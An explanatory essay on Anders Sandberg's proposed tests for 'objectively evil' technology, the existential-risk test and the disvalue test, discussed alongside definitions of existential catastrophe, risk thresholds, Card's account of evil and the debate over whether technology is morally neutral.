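# When a Technology Is Too Harmful to Develop: Tests Based on Predictable Risk and Missing Benefit

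## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Most arguments about technologies concern how to keep the good they do and limit the harm. A smaller debate concerns technologies that do so much harm, for so little benefit, that nobody should develop them. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed two tests for identifying such technologies and called any technology that meets either one "objectively evil". A technology meets the existential-risk test if people can foresee that it will substantially raise the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It meets the disvalue test if people can foresee that it will significantly add to death, suffering or anything else that makes the world worse. Under both tests, a technology is exempt if it has a large enough benefit of the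 right kind.

The proposal began as a reply to "10 Horrifying Technologies That Should Never Be Allowed To Exist", an article by George Dvorsky, a contributing editor at the website io9. California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) dates the article to 16 September 2014 in its *Selected news and articles*. In the copy that Gizmodo ran in Australia, Dvorsky granted that many of the technologies on his list also had tremendously good uses. Nanotechnology, for example, might end scarcity and clean up the environment, and he called for a moratorium only on its weaponised form. But he also wrote that "some technologies are objectively evil", and he quoted Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at Cal Poly, against the idea that technology is morally neutral. Dvorsky gave no rule for distinguishing evil technologies from the rest.

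A reader asked in the comments, "Who will have the responsibility of classifying and preventing 'objectively evil' technology?" Sandberg (2014), in *Objectively evil technology*, replied that this was obviously a job for people with doctorates in philosophy, and that not having one would not stop him. His reply came within about ten days of the list, judging by its place on the blog page that opens with his *Back to the future*, where it stands two entries before a post for Petrov Day (26 September).

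Sandberg started by sorting the ten entries according to what is bad about them.

| Technology | Dvorsky's worry | Sandberg's group |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised nanotechnology | Self-replicating machines eat the planet's resources | Danger |
| Artificial superintelligence | People end up at the mercy of a system they may not know how to make friendly | Danger |
| Robots designed to kill | An arms race ends in machines that outfight any force under human control | Danger |
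| Weaponised pathogens | A fanatic rebuilds or worsens a virus from its published genome | Danger |
| Conscious machines | The first artificial minds suffer | Disvalue |
| Virtual prisons | An uploaded convict serves 1,000 years in eight and a half hours | Disvalue |
| Hell engineering | Simulated torment without limit of length or intensity | Disvalue |
| Mind reading | A police state punishes thoughts | Autonomy |
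| Brain hacking | Outsiders alter people's minds through implants | Autonomy |
| Time travel | Paradoxes, and contact between civilisations that ends badly | None |

Time travel is the exception because Sandberg found no direct danger in it. Dvorsky's examples came from films, and Sandberg commented that writers invent dangers to keep the plot moving. He doubted that contact between civilisations always ends badly, offering Japan as an arguable exception, and he knew of no plausible physics in which time travel itself would hurt anyone. He granted only that it could be dangerous indirectly, because time loops would allow enormously powerful computation, and with it superintelligence.

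Sandberg suggested that existential risk links the other nine. Extinction is only one way for humanity to lose its future. A totalitarian system that resists all change could prevent everything people might otherwise have achieved, and people could also make the world hellish and go on living in it. If those outcomes count, the groups carry much the same kind of risk. Pathogens and self-replicating machines threaten extinction, mind reading could help make a tyranny permanent, and engineered hells could fill the future with misery. He acknowledged that the fit is loose, saying the technologies could cause existential risk "or at least bad enough approximations". That qualification matters because a state that put a few hundred convicts in virtual prisons would do something vile to them without much changing humanity's prospects. Only the disvalue test is useful in a case like that.

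### Existential risk and extinction

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, which writers have defined in several ways that cover different sets of events. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) sorted these definitions, beginning with the simplest, the extinction of the human species.

The definition of the catastrophe as human extinction needs two changes. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition should cover only *premature* extinction. The species also doesn't matter for its own sake. If humans evolved into a different species, or gave way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for a good life, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but that would not necessarily be terrible. Greaves therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction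 of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

Even the repaired version leaves out cases that worry people who study these risks just as much, and in all of them people survive:

- A nuclear war or a pandemic kills most of humanity, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most people who ever live afterwards live badly.
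- Extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

To include them, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, with immediate, painless extinction counting as a loss of 100%. Under this definition, a lasting world tyranny is an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives, while a peaceful handover to worthy successors is not one, even though our species ends.

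One more repair concerns uncertainty. Suppose that somebody helps a stranger across the road, and that through a long chain of accidents the delay leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. If only the actual loss of value matters, the helping hand was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not absurd, and she prefers a definition in terms of *expected* value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The probabilities she has in mind are the ones that the available evidence supports. Leaving out some refinements, an event is then an existential catastrophe when

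E(now) − E(event) > α × [E(now) − E(extinction)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(event) is its expected value if the event happened, and E(extinction) is its expected value if humanity died out immediately. The number α is a large fraction; Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Her example of a global dictatorship shows how the formula works. The regime will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1% chance that people overthrow it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 as things stand, 5 under the regime and 0 after extinction. If the regime takes over, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The takeover destroys about 94% of the value that extinction would destroy, so it passes the 90% threshold and counts as an existential catastrophe.

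The example also bears on the best-known definitions, which use the term "potential". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition is probably the most cited, wrote in 2013 of premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover has not reduced it, since a future worth 100 can still be reached through the escape hatch. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes sense in these definitions only as another name for expected value. The familiar wording, a permanent and drastic loss of potential, can stay if it has that meaning.

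In a case Greaves regards as unrealistic, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and the world returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but a definition of existential risk that requires permanent loss excludes it because it ends. A machine built to create such suffering might therefore pass Sandberg's existential-risk test, but it would fail the disvalue test.

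Not everyone agrees that extinction would be very bad. The belief that it would be is natural for anyone who judges the world by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, because extinction would prevent nearly all of that welfare. People who hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody may not share this belief, since never existing isn't bad for anyone. Others give relieving suffering such priority over happiness that they don't see an empty world as a great loss, and a few writers think other animals would be better off without us. Greaves observes that many of these doubters would still count a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. For them the existential-risk test would rule out some technologies, though a different set, and the disvalue test might matter more.

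### Value, duty and permission

*Disvalue* is whatever makes the world worse. For example, a migraine is bad even if the sufferer misses no work and spoils nobody's evening. Sandberg names two kinds of disvalue, death and suffering, and on some views lost autonomy or lost dignity also counts.

Expected value, which Greaves's formula uses, also applies to small decisions. A driver who can pay £3 to park or run a 10% risk of a £60 fine faces an expected cost of £6 for not paying, and on those figures alone should buy the ticket. Multiplying probability by harm also explains why tiny chances of enormous disasters get so much attention. In a post on exotic physics experiments from that same autumn, Sandberg noted that almost any probability that is not vanishingly small becomes too large a risk when multiplied by the value of the whole species, which he put at no less than 7 billion lives. A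 one-in-a-million chance of killing 7 billion people amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

*Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Suppose a man's sister has knitted him an ugly scarf, and he wonders whether to say he likes it. If he is a consequentialist, he asks only whether the lie would leave people better off than the truth, counting her pleasure now, her trust in him later and the chance that she will knit him another.

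According to *deontology*, some acts are wrong because they break a duty or violate a right, even when they do no harm or would do some good. If someone secretly reads a friend's diary, for example, a deontologist can hold that this wrongs the friend even if she never finds out and it has no other effects. Most deontologists also care about consequences, but they deny that consequences alone determine whether an act is wrong.

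An act is *morally permissible* if it breaks no moral requirement, even if it isn't the best thing one could do. On most views, spending a free Saturday watching television is permissible, though a few hours at a food bank would do more good. (The strictest consequentialists disagree, since they hold that only the best available act is right.) Sandberg's phrase depends on this idea of permissibility. "Evil" usually describes people and their motives, so it sounds odd when applied to a virus or a brain implant. But Sandberg concludes that technologies that strongly increase existential risk without a commensurate benefit are "impermissible", meaning that people may not develop them.

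### Why existential threats might come first

Sandberg describes himself as a consequentialist, but he maintains that many moral theories, not only his own, appear to put existential threats ahead of lesser disasters and most other moral concerns. He doesn't argue for this claim, and it needs an argument, because the most familiar case for the priority rests on multiplying small probabilities by vast stakes, which someone who doubts that morality is a matter of adding up outcomes has no obvious reason to find persuasive.

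A deontologist could object to developing a technology because of what people owe one another. Suppose a laboratory makes a pathogen able to kill everyone, and there is a small chance that it escapes. The laboratory exposes every living person to a risk of death, though hardly any of them agreed to it and most get nothing for it. A deontologist who believes that people have a right not to bear such risks on those terms can object on behalf of each person separately, without adding up welfare or appealing to future generations. The objection has to allow for ordinary life, since every driver also imposes a small risk of death on strangers who never consented. The usual reply is that nearly everyone gains from a world with cars, which makes the argument depend on a benefit, as Sandberg's own tests do.

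This gives a reason against building the pathogen, but not yet a reason to treat extinction as worse than other disasters. The deontologist can support that ranking by pointing to what comes afterwards. Survivors of an ordinary disaster can rebuild, compensate the injured and hold someone responsible, whereas extinction leaves nobody to make a claim or answer one. Greaves cites the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Stefan Riedener for other accounts of how premature extinction might be enormously bad for reasons besides lost welfare. Riedener's account comes from the tradition of Thomas Aquinas.

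The argument from imposed risk works best for catastrophes that would strike people now alive. A technology that endangers only people born three hundred years from now wrongs no one alive today, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people who do not yet exist can have rights against us.

"Priority" can also mean that reducing existential risk overrides every other duty, which is more than a deontologist should grant. Someone can believe that nobody may build the pathogen and still refuse to let a government imprison innocent scientists to prevent it from being built. The existential-risk test requires only the weaker claim that existential risk is an exceptionally strong reason against developing a technology, because the test concerns what developers may make and leaves open what others may do to stop them.

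## The two proposed tests, clause by clause

Sandberg states his two tests near the end of *Objectively evil technology*, after several paragraphs of doubt about value and autonomy, and he says only that the criteria "could be" these:

- The existential-risk test: "It predictably increases existential risk substantially without commensurate benefits."
- The disvalue test: it "predictably increases the amount of death, suffering or other forms of disvalue significantly", again without commensurate benefits.

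The proposal joins the two tests with "or", so meeting either one is enough to condemn a technology. To meet a test, a technology has to satisfy every clause in it. Someone defending a technology therefore has to show that it fails at least one clause of each test. The maker of a nerve gas could answer the existential-risk test by showing that the gas can't threaten humanity as a whole, but would still have to answer the disvalue test by showing a benefit large enough to justify the deaths.

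Earlier in the post, Sandberg condemned technologies that "strongly increase" existential risk without enough benefit, but did not mention prediction. The word "predictably" narrows the tests to dangers that people can foresee. But it modifies "increases", which leaves it unclear whether the lack of benefit has to be foreseeable too. Suppose a laboratory builds something dangerous and apparently useless, and ten years later someone finds that it cures malaria. Under a literal reading, neither test rules out the technology, because it turned out to have a benefit. But it would be odd to credit developers for benefits they couldn't foresee while excusing them for harms they couldn't foresee, so the sensible reading applies foresight to both.

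### What the existential-risk test adds

Most existential catastrophes would kill a great many people, and the disvalue test already covers death. The existential-risk test therefore seems unnecessary unless such a catastrophe is bad in some way beyond the deaths it causes.

In *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, the philosopher Simon Coghlan quotes a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that isolates that further way. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. If only the deaths count, the difference between peace and the 99% war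 is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit can be right only if the end of humanity involves some loss besides those last 80 million deaths.

He was right about what most people think. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on researchers who gave versions of the case to 1,251 members of the British public. In the basic version, the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people, and fewer than a quarter of those who read it thought the step from there to extinction was the greater difference. Counting deaths alone also makes the first step greater, since it kills 80% of people and the second kills the remaining 20%. The result doesn't show that the respondents cared nothing about the future, and a majority can't settle which difference is greater.

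The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity survives, but in that case others will outlive them. The extra harm of extinction might include the lost welfare of future people, and some philosophers also point to the loss of humanity itself, which they see as something valuable that already exists and is worth conserving. On Coghlan's reading, Parfit cared most about the progress in ethics that extinction would cut short, and Coghlan would add science, art and much else. The utilitarian R. M. Hare called such things mere "ideals" and thought them good only so far as they are good for someone. As Coghlan tells it, Hare thought the worst calamity would be for sentient life to go on in suffering without enough enjoyment to make up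 for it, and the second worst would be the end of sentient life.

The meaning of "disvalue" also affects whether the existential-risk test rules out any technology that the disvalue test would allow. A gas that painlessly sterilised everyone, in a world where nobody minded, would cause no early deaths or suffering, but it would leave humanity with no future. If disvalue is anything that makes the world worse, then people who think the empty future does so can use the disvalue test against the gas, and the existential-risk test adds only emphasis. But when Sandberg sorts Dvorsky's list, he describes disvalue as the creation of very negative states of experience. The gas creates no disvalue in that narrower sense, so only the existential-risk test rules it out.

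With the narrower sense of disvalue, the two tests miss some large losses. Suppose a technology is certain to reduce the value of humanity's future by 40%, through a mild and painless stagnation that never ends. The loss is below 50%, the lower of the two thresholds for existential catastrophe that Greaves thinks reasonable, and it involves no suffering, so neither test applies. Yet the expected loss is the same as from a 40% chance of painless extinction, which the existential-risk test would surely rule out. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on the website of the research group Forethought, argues that people can substantially change the long-term future in many ways besides reducing existential risk. It argues that looking at existential risk alone would make sense if the likely futures fell into two groups of very different value with little in between. If they don't, Sandberg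 needs either the broad sense of disvalue or a third test.

### Predictable risk and predictable catastrophe

A risk is a probability, so predicting a higher risk is different from predicting a disaster. Someone who puts a second bullet into a six-chamber revolver predictably doubles the risk, from one in six to one in three, but can't predict that the gun will fire, and it probably won't.

The existential-risk test depends only on whether a technology foreseeably and substantially raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, so a developer can't avoid it by showing that catastrophe is unlikely. If a technology raises the chance from 1% to 3%, the test applies as long as two percentage points counts as a substantial increase, even though there is still a 97% chance that no such catastrophe happens.

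Unlike the other test, the disvalue test refers to the *amount* of death and suffering and doesn't mention risk. Suppose a reactor design has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a million people. The danger is far too small to be existential. Most likely nobody dies, so the design doesn't predictably increase the amount of death, and read literally, it meets neither test. But its expected toll is 20,000 deaths, as many as the highest figure Sandberg quotes for landmines in a year (15,000 to 20,000), and he thinks one can make a case that landmines meet the disvalue test. It is hard to see why 20,000 deaths should count when they happen steadily but not when they are the expected toll of a gamble. Reading "amount" as "expected amount" removes this inconsistency, and both tests then apply to gambles in the same way.

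Neither test specifies who must be able to make the prediction. Sandberg accepts that some technologies turn out badly in ways nobody could predict, and he doesn't think it immoral to develop them. But he also holds that developers have a responsibility to think carefully about what their technology might lead to. For example, he says that someone whose baby-tickling machine involves black holes has good reason to be cautious. A danger can therefore be predictable even if nobody predicted it, since otherwise developers could avoid blame by not looking for risks.

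### The choice of baseline

An increase is a comparison between two situations, but the tests include only one of them. For example, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century might depend on who builds a technology and when.

| What happens | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 2% |
| A careful laboratory builds it now | 5% |
| A careless rival builds it | 8% |
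| The careful laboratory waits for a safeguard and then builds it | 2.5% |

The careful laboratory adds three percentage points of risk by building the technology now if nobody would otherwise build it, and two and a half points if the laboratory could have waited for the safeguard. If the rival would otherwise build it, building now lowers the risk by three points.

The wording of the tests favours comparison with a world where nobody builds the technology, because the subject of both sentences is the technology itself, not any one developer's decision. This comparison also gives every laboratory the same answer, which a comparison with a rival does not. Two laboratories can each believe that they are the careful one and start building, thinking they are making the world safer, while the risk rises from 2% to at least 5%.

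Still, the rival matters to what a single laboratory ought to do. Let q be the chance that the rival builds the technology if the laboratory stays out. Staying out then leaves a risk of

2% × (1 − q) + 8% × q = 2% + 6% × q

while building it leaves a risk of 5%, assuming that the laboratory's success stops the rival. Building is the safer choice only if q is above one half. The laboratory would also have to consider whether its own project makes the rival hurry. So even when a technology meets the existential-risk test, one careful developer may have a decent case for building it, and a judgement on the technology doesn't automatically carry over to everyone who works on it.

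Some technologies on Dvorsky's list, such as weaponised pathogens, already exist. A world without them is no longer an option, so the useful comparison is with a world where nobody makes more of them or improves them.

Sandberg himself writes that a risky technology might no longer be unacceptable if people can get the protective technology into place first. He later worked on this idea at length. *Differential technology development*, a paper he wrote with Sandbrink, Hobbs and two others, proposes that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, since some technologies reduce the risks of others or can replace them, as low-emission technologies do. His chapter of the same title, *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early precedent in the Mohists, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers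 out of attacking other states, and they spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities in danger, hoping to make aggression impractical.

If the order of arrival matters, a judgement about a technology must say when it applies. The same technology can fail the existential-risk test this decade and pass it in the next, so Dvorsky's claim that certain technologies should *never* exist is stronger than the tests can support. But waiting can achieve the 2.5% in the table only if someone is working on the safeguard and the rival also waits.

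A technology may also raise one existential risk and lower another. Sandberg's example is a global surveillance state, which might be a decent defence against people who develop biological or nanotechnological weapons but would bring a risk of totalitarianism. Suppose it added two percentage points of risk from tyranny and removed three from weapons. One could say that total risk falls by a point, so the technology doesn't increase existential risk, or, as Sandberg does, that it adds two points of risk and has the benefit of removing three. The result is the same either way, as long as the three points aren't counted both in the total and as a benefit.

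### How large an increase counts

Sandberg calls "significantly" a weasel word, and he gives no figure for it or for "substantially". A threshold could be relative (a proportion of the existing risk or harm) or absolute (a fixed addition to it).

A relative threshold gives strange results for existential risk. Suppose an increase counts as substantial when it adds a tenth to the existing risk. In a world with a 20% chance of extinction this century, a technology could add just under two percentage points without reaching the threshold. With 8 billion people alive, that is almost 160 million expected deaths. In a world with a 0.1% chance of extinction, the limit would be 800,000 expected deaths. Each developer may therefore add more risk when the world is already more dangerous, and it is hard to think of a reason for this.

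Comparing a risk with its existing level is more persuasive when the same risk exists in nature. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider could make the vacuum of space collapse into a more stable state, which would destroy the Earth and eventually all ordinary matter. They showed that a collider was much less likely to cause this collapse than natural events were to have already caused one close enough to have reached us. Even so, the physicist Adrian Kent wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the question of whether this is reassuring enough deserves another look.

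Sandberg's own example suggests an absolute threshold for the disvalue test. He compares deaths from landmines with the about 1.2 million deaths a year on the roads. Landmines kill fewer than 2% as many people as traffic does, so they add proportionally little to the world's deaths, but he still thinks one can make a case against them.

An absolute threshold needs a number, and the numbers proposed for catastrophes vary enormously. Kent examined the safety case for a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, which some feared might create a lump of exotic matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million and called this bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that, to be consistent with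 established policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations were given no value.

At the other extreme, he cites Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project. According to a published interview, Compton would have called off the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Compton's limit is 3 billion times Kent's, though Compton's was for one series of wartime tests and Kent's is for each year. Kent found that hardly anyone had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He wanted people to agree on limits well in advance, with the help of experts who had no stake in the experiment.

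Even an agreed limit on the risk from each technology could fail to limit the total risk. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, a thousand technologies could each carry a 9 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe and pass. If those risks are independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 8.6%. A developer could also divide one dangerous technology into several parts that each look harmless. Any absolute threshold therefore also needs a cap on the total risk, or at least a rule for what counts as one technology.

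The adverbs "substantially" and "significantly" are there because "evil" is such a strong word. Without them, only the comparison of harms and benefits would remain, and an alarm clock that annoys people slightly more than it helps them would be objectively evil.

### What "objectively" can mean

Neither Dvorsky nor Sandberg defines "objectively evil". The phrase could mean that a technology is evil regardless of what anyone thinks. It could mean that careful people with the same evidence would reach the same judgement. It could also mean that the judgement takes every fact into account, including facts that nobody could have known at the time.

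The word "predictably" excludes judgement on all the facts. If a technology ruins the future by a route that nobody could have foreseen, it has been a disaster, but it never met either test. (Philosophers would say that the tests concern evidence-relative and not fact-relative wrongness.)

Agreement among people who share the same evidence is a more realistic aim, though it is easier to reach on some parts of the tests than on others. Careful people can often agree on roughly how likely a technology is to kill, and there is little room for dispute about whether humanity is extinct. But evidence won't determine how large an increase is substantial or what benefit would justify it. Two physicists can agree that the risk from a collider is at most one in a hundred million and still disagree about whether to switch it on.

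Sandberg writes as though ethics has truths independent of opinion. He warns that "we might be wrong about value", and that suffering may not count morally, in which case hell engineering would do no harm. People can be wrong about value only if there is something to be right about. But the same warning means he can't be sure his tests pick out the technologies that really are evil.

So the word "objectively" overstates what the tests provide, which is at most a shared method. People who use the same probabilities, values and thresholds will get the same answer, and others can at least see where they disagree.

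### Whether "evil" is the right word

People often call anything very bad "evil", including earthquakes. Philosophers who write about evil usually use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil*, they all accept that only a morally responsible agent can perform an evil action. Hurricanes, rattlesnakes and technologies aren't morally responsible, so if the word applies anywhere in Sandberg's tests, it applies to the developers.

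The account of evil by Claudia Card, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, comes close to his tests. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2002 book *The Atrocity Paradigm*, she originally defined an evil as a reasonably foreseeable harm that someone culpably inflicts or tolerates, and that "deprives, or seriously risks depriving, others of the basics" of a tolerable or decent life. Card (2010) replaced culpability with inexcusability, defining evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". The University of Wisconsin–Madison explains that she made the change to include evils that many people commit together. The revised definition suits technologies well, since few of them have a single creator.

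Much of this agrees with Sandberg. A reasonably foreseeable harm is a predictable one, and a wrong is hard to call inexcusable if a large enough benefit justified the act. Card doesn't require malice either. In an interview for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001), she said that the wrongdoing can be negligent or reckless, which is how most people imagine a laboratory causing a catastrophe. Other philosophers require more than this for evil. Todd Calder holds that evildoers intend their victims to suffer significant harm, and Hillel Steiner holds that they take pleasure in doing wrong. By their standards, a careless laboratory that endangered everyone on Earth would act very wrongly without doing evil.

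But Card and Sandberg measure harm differently. For Card, a harm is intolerable if it makes an individual victim's life not worth living from that person's own point of view. Sandberg's disvalue test concerns the total harm. A device that gave a billion people a mild headache every day would add a significant amount of suffering, though no victim's life would be intolerable. A virtual prison that tormented three convicts would be an evil for Card, but it might add too little to the world's total suffering to count as significant.

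Another difficulty is that Card's later formula doesn't mention risk, although her 2002 definition includes harms that people only risk suffering. Beit-Arie (2024) uses the later formula in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?* and considers the objection that a mere threat is not an intolerable harm. Beit-Arie replies that people on threatened coasts already suffer, because the danger causes debilitating fear and spoils their attachment to their homes. That is a reasonable answer for rising seas, which people know about, but it wouldn't help with a pathogen that could escape from a secret laboratory, since nobody outside would be afraid of it. The 2002 wording handles that case more simply because it includes risk.

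A deeper problem is that Card's definition already includes wrongdoing. One must know that an act is wrong before calling the harm from it an evil, but Sandberg's tests are supposed to determine whether developing the technology is wrong. Card's account can help someone decide how strongly to condemn a wrong, but it can't replace the tests.

Critics have also doubted that her concept stays distinct from ordinary moral judgement. A review of *Confronting Evils* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that she has removed both malevolence and the idea of something extraordinary from the concept, and that people weigh harms against reasons in any moral judgement. Calder (2022) argues in *Evil and Feminist Ethics* that her theory can't separate doing evil from being complicit in it. This is a practical worry for technology because thousands of people may contribute to a dangerous system,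 and it would be harsh to judge an engineer who tested one valve as one judges the director who ordered the work.

Sandberg's word "impermissible", which he uses earlier in his post, would cover nearly everything the tests are meant to establish. It describes the act of developing the technology, which can be impermissible this year and permissible once a safeguard exists. It also leaves open how much anyone is to blame, which no clause of the tests addresses. But it doesn't convey gravity, since minor offences such as illegal parking may also be impermissible. Beit-Arie wants to call climate change "evil" because evils call for faster and more serious action than other wrongs, and someone might want the label for weaponised pathogens for the same reason. "Gravely wrong to develop" would convey that seriousness without implying that the developers are wicked.

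### Lin's simpler test

Dvorsky's article also quoted a much simpler rule from Patrick Lin. Most technologies have good and bad uses, Lin said, and "a greater likelihood of bad uses than good ones" may be a reason not to develop one. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduces his remarks on its page *10 Horrifying Technologies That Should Never Be Allowed To Exist*.

Lin's rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out how good or bad the uses are. Suppose that a technology has a 99% chance of a good use worth 1 and a 1% chance of a bad use worth −1,000. The good use is 99 times as likely, so Lin's rule gives no reason to hold back. The expected value is

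0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 0.99 − 10 = −9.01

and on those figures nobody should build it. The chance of the bad use would have to fall below 1 in 1,001 before the technology became worth having. The rule can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a technology has a 60% chance of a bad use worth −1 and a 40% chance of a good use worth 1,000, Lin's rule counts against it, although its expected value is 399.4.

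Lin was talking to a journalist, and he said only that the balance of likelihoods *may* be *a* reason, not that a technology is acceptable whenever good uses are likelier. His rule also doesn't specify whether "likelihood" means the chance that a given use is bad or the chance that at least one bad use occurs. If people use a technology a thousand times and each use has a 1% chance of being bad, about 990 uses will be good and 10 bad, but the chance of at least one bad use is above 99.99%.

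Sandberg's tests take severity into account. If the bad use in the 99-to-1 case caused human extinction, the existential-risk test would apply as long as a 1% chance counts as substantial. If it caused a smaller disaster, the disvalue test would apply only if we read it as counting expected deaths and suffering, because the most likely result is that nothing bad happens.

Accounting for severity requires estimating how much worse one outcome is than another, not just ranking them. Writing about nuclear deterrence, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) considered a policy change that would make nuclear war less likely and Soviet domination more likely. His principle is that a policy is better if it reduces the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a much less bad one, provided the rise is not significantly greater than the fall. In the 99-to-1 case, refusing to build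 the technology removes a 1% chance of the disaster but raises the chance of going without the good use from 1% to 100%. The rise is 99 times the fall, so the principle doesn't apply. The case against building depends instead on the disaster being a thousand times as bad as the good use is good.

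## Dual use: whether a technology or only its use can be wrong

Lin's rule counts the good and bad uses of a technology, and Sandberg's tests compare its harms with its benefits. Both assume that developing a technology can be wrong. But many people think that technology is morally neutral and that only its users can do wrong, as in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which works equally well for building a house and for crushing a skull (Sybren Heyndels, *Technology and Neutrality*, 2023).

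### The argument for neutrality

The slogan condenses a short argument:

1. An artefact, such as a gun or a bridge, has no aims.
2. Only something with aims can do wrong.
3. So artefacts can't do wrong, and any wrong must lie in how people use them.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defends neutrality with an argument about values instead of aims. For Pitt, a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and it motivates action. In Heyndels's reconstruction, Pitt argues that an artefact could contain moral values only if we could observe them there, and that we can't. Looking at a road or a bridge, Pitt sees "bricks and stones and pavement", and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He concludes that no artefact could ever have moral values, a claim that a single counterexample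 would refute, even an imaginary one.

Heyndels disputes the claim that nobody can observe values in artefacts. A list of a bridge's materials, weight and shape leaves out what the bridge is for. Similarly, a hammer or a car is defective if it fails to do its job, but a purely physical description doesn't include that job. Researchers can learn what an artefact is for in ordinary ways, as historians do when they study a planner's intentions. If they learn that a city fitted spikes to its benches to stop homeless people sleeping there, and that the spikes mostly have that effect, they have evidence about the values behind the benches as well as their physical properties.

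Pitt could grant all this and say that the cruelty belongs to the city council. Heyndels comes close to that position, since he holds that the values in artefacts come from what people intend or culpably overlook, and that people bear the responsibility. The remaining dispute is whether "this bench is cruel" means anything more than "cruel people designed this bench".

### Winner's bridges and Lin's gas chambers

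*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner, gives the best-known examples against the view that technology is neutral. It describes some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built them, wanted to keep twelve-foot-tall buses off his parkways, according to his biographer Robert Caro. Poor people and black people mostly travelled by bus, so the bridges made it harder for them to reach Jones Beach, Moses's public park. The bridges kept people out even though the drivers who passed under them did nothing wrong.

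Later writers have disputed Caro's evidence. Heyndels replies that a merely possible example is enough to answer Pitt, and a bridge that low would stop buses whatever its builder intended. But the doubt does weaken the charge of racism, which depends on what Moses wanted.

Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s, and it cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody claimed the researchers had plotted this. The farmers who bought the machine used it to pick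 tomatoes, as its designers intended.

Anyone who looks only for misuse will find none here, and yet thousands of people lost their living. The philosopher David Morrow has an argument that helps to explain how this can happen. As IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises it, technologies aren't always neutral because they change what each option costs. Once large growers have harvesters, a small grower who goes on picking by hand pays for it in lost sales. (Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, reassess Morrow's dispute with Pitt, so the matter is far from closed.)

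Winner claims that designs can favour some social arrangements over others, but that alone doesn't make a design wrong. California produced more tomatoes after the harvester arrived, and more cheaply. To decide whether anyone should have built the machine, one would still have to weigh those gains against the lost farms and jobs.

Lin gives a blunter counterexample, the gas chamber. In remarks that Stanford CIS reproduces, he says that some technologies "are born from evil and don't have redeeming uses". He means rooms built to kill people, so it would be beside the point for a defender of neutrality to reply that people also fumigate timber in sealed rooms with a gas supply. A better reply is that every use of such a room is murder, so the wrong still lies in the uses. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't justify building one.

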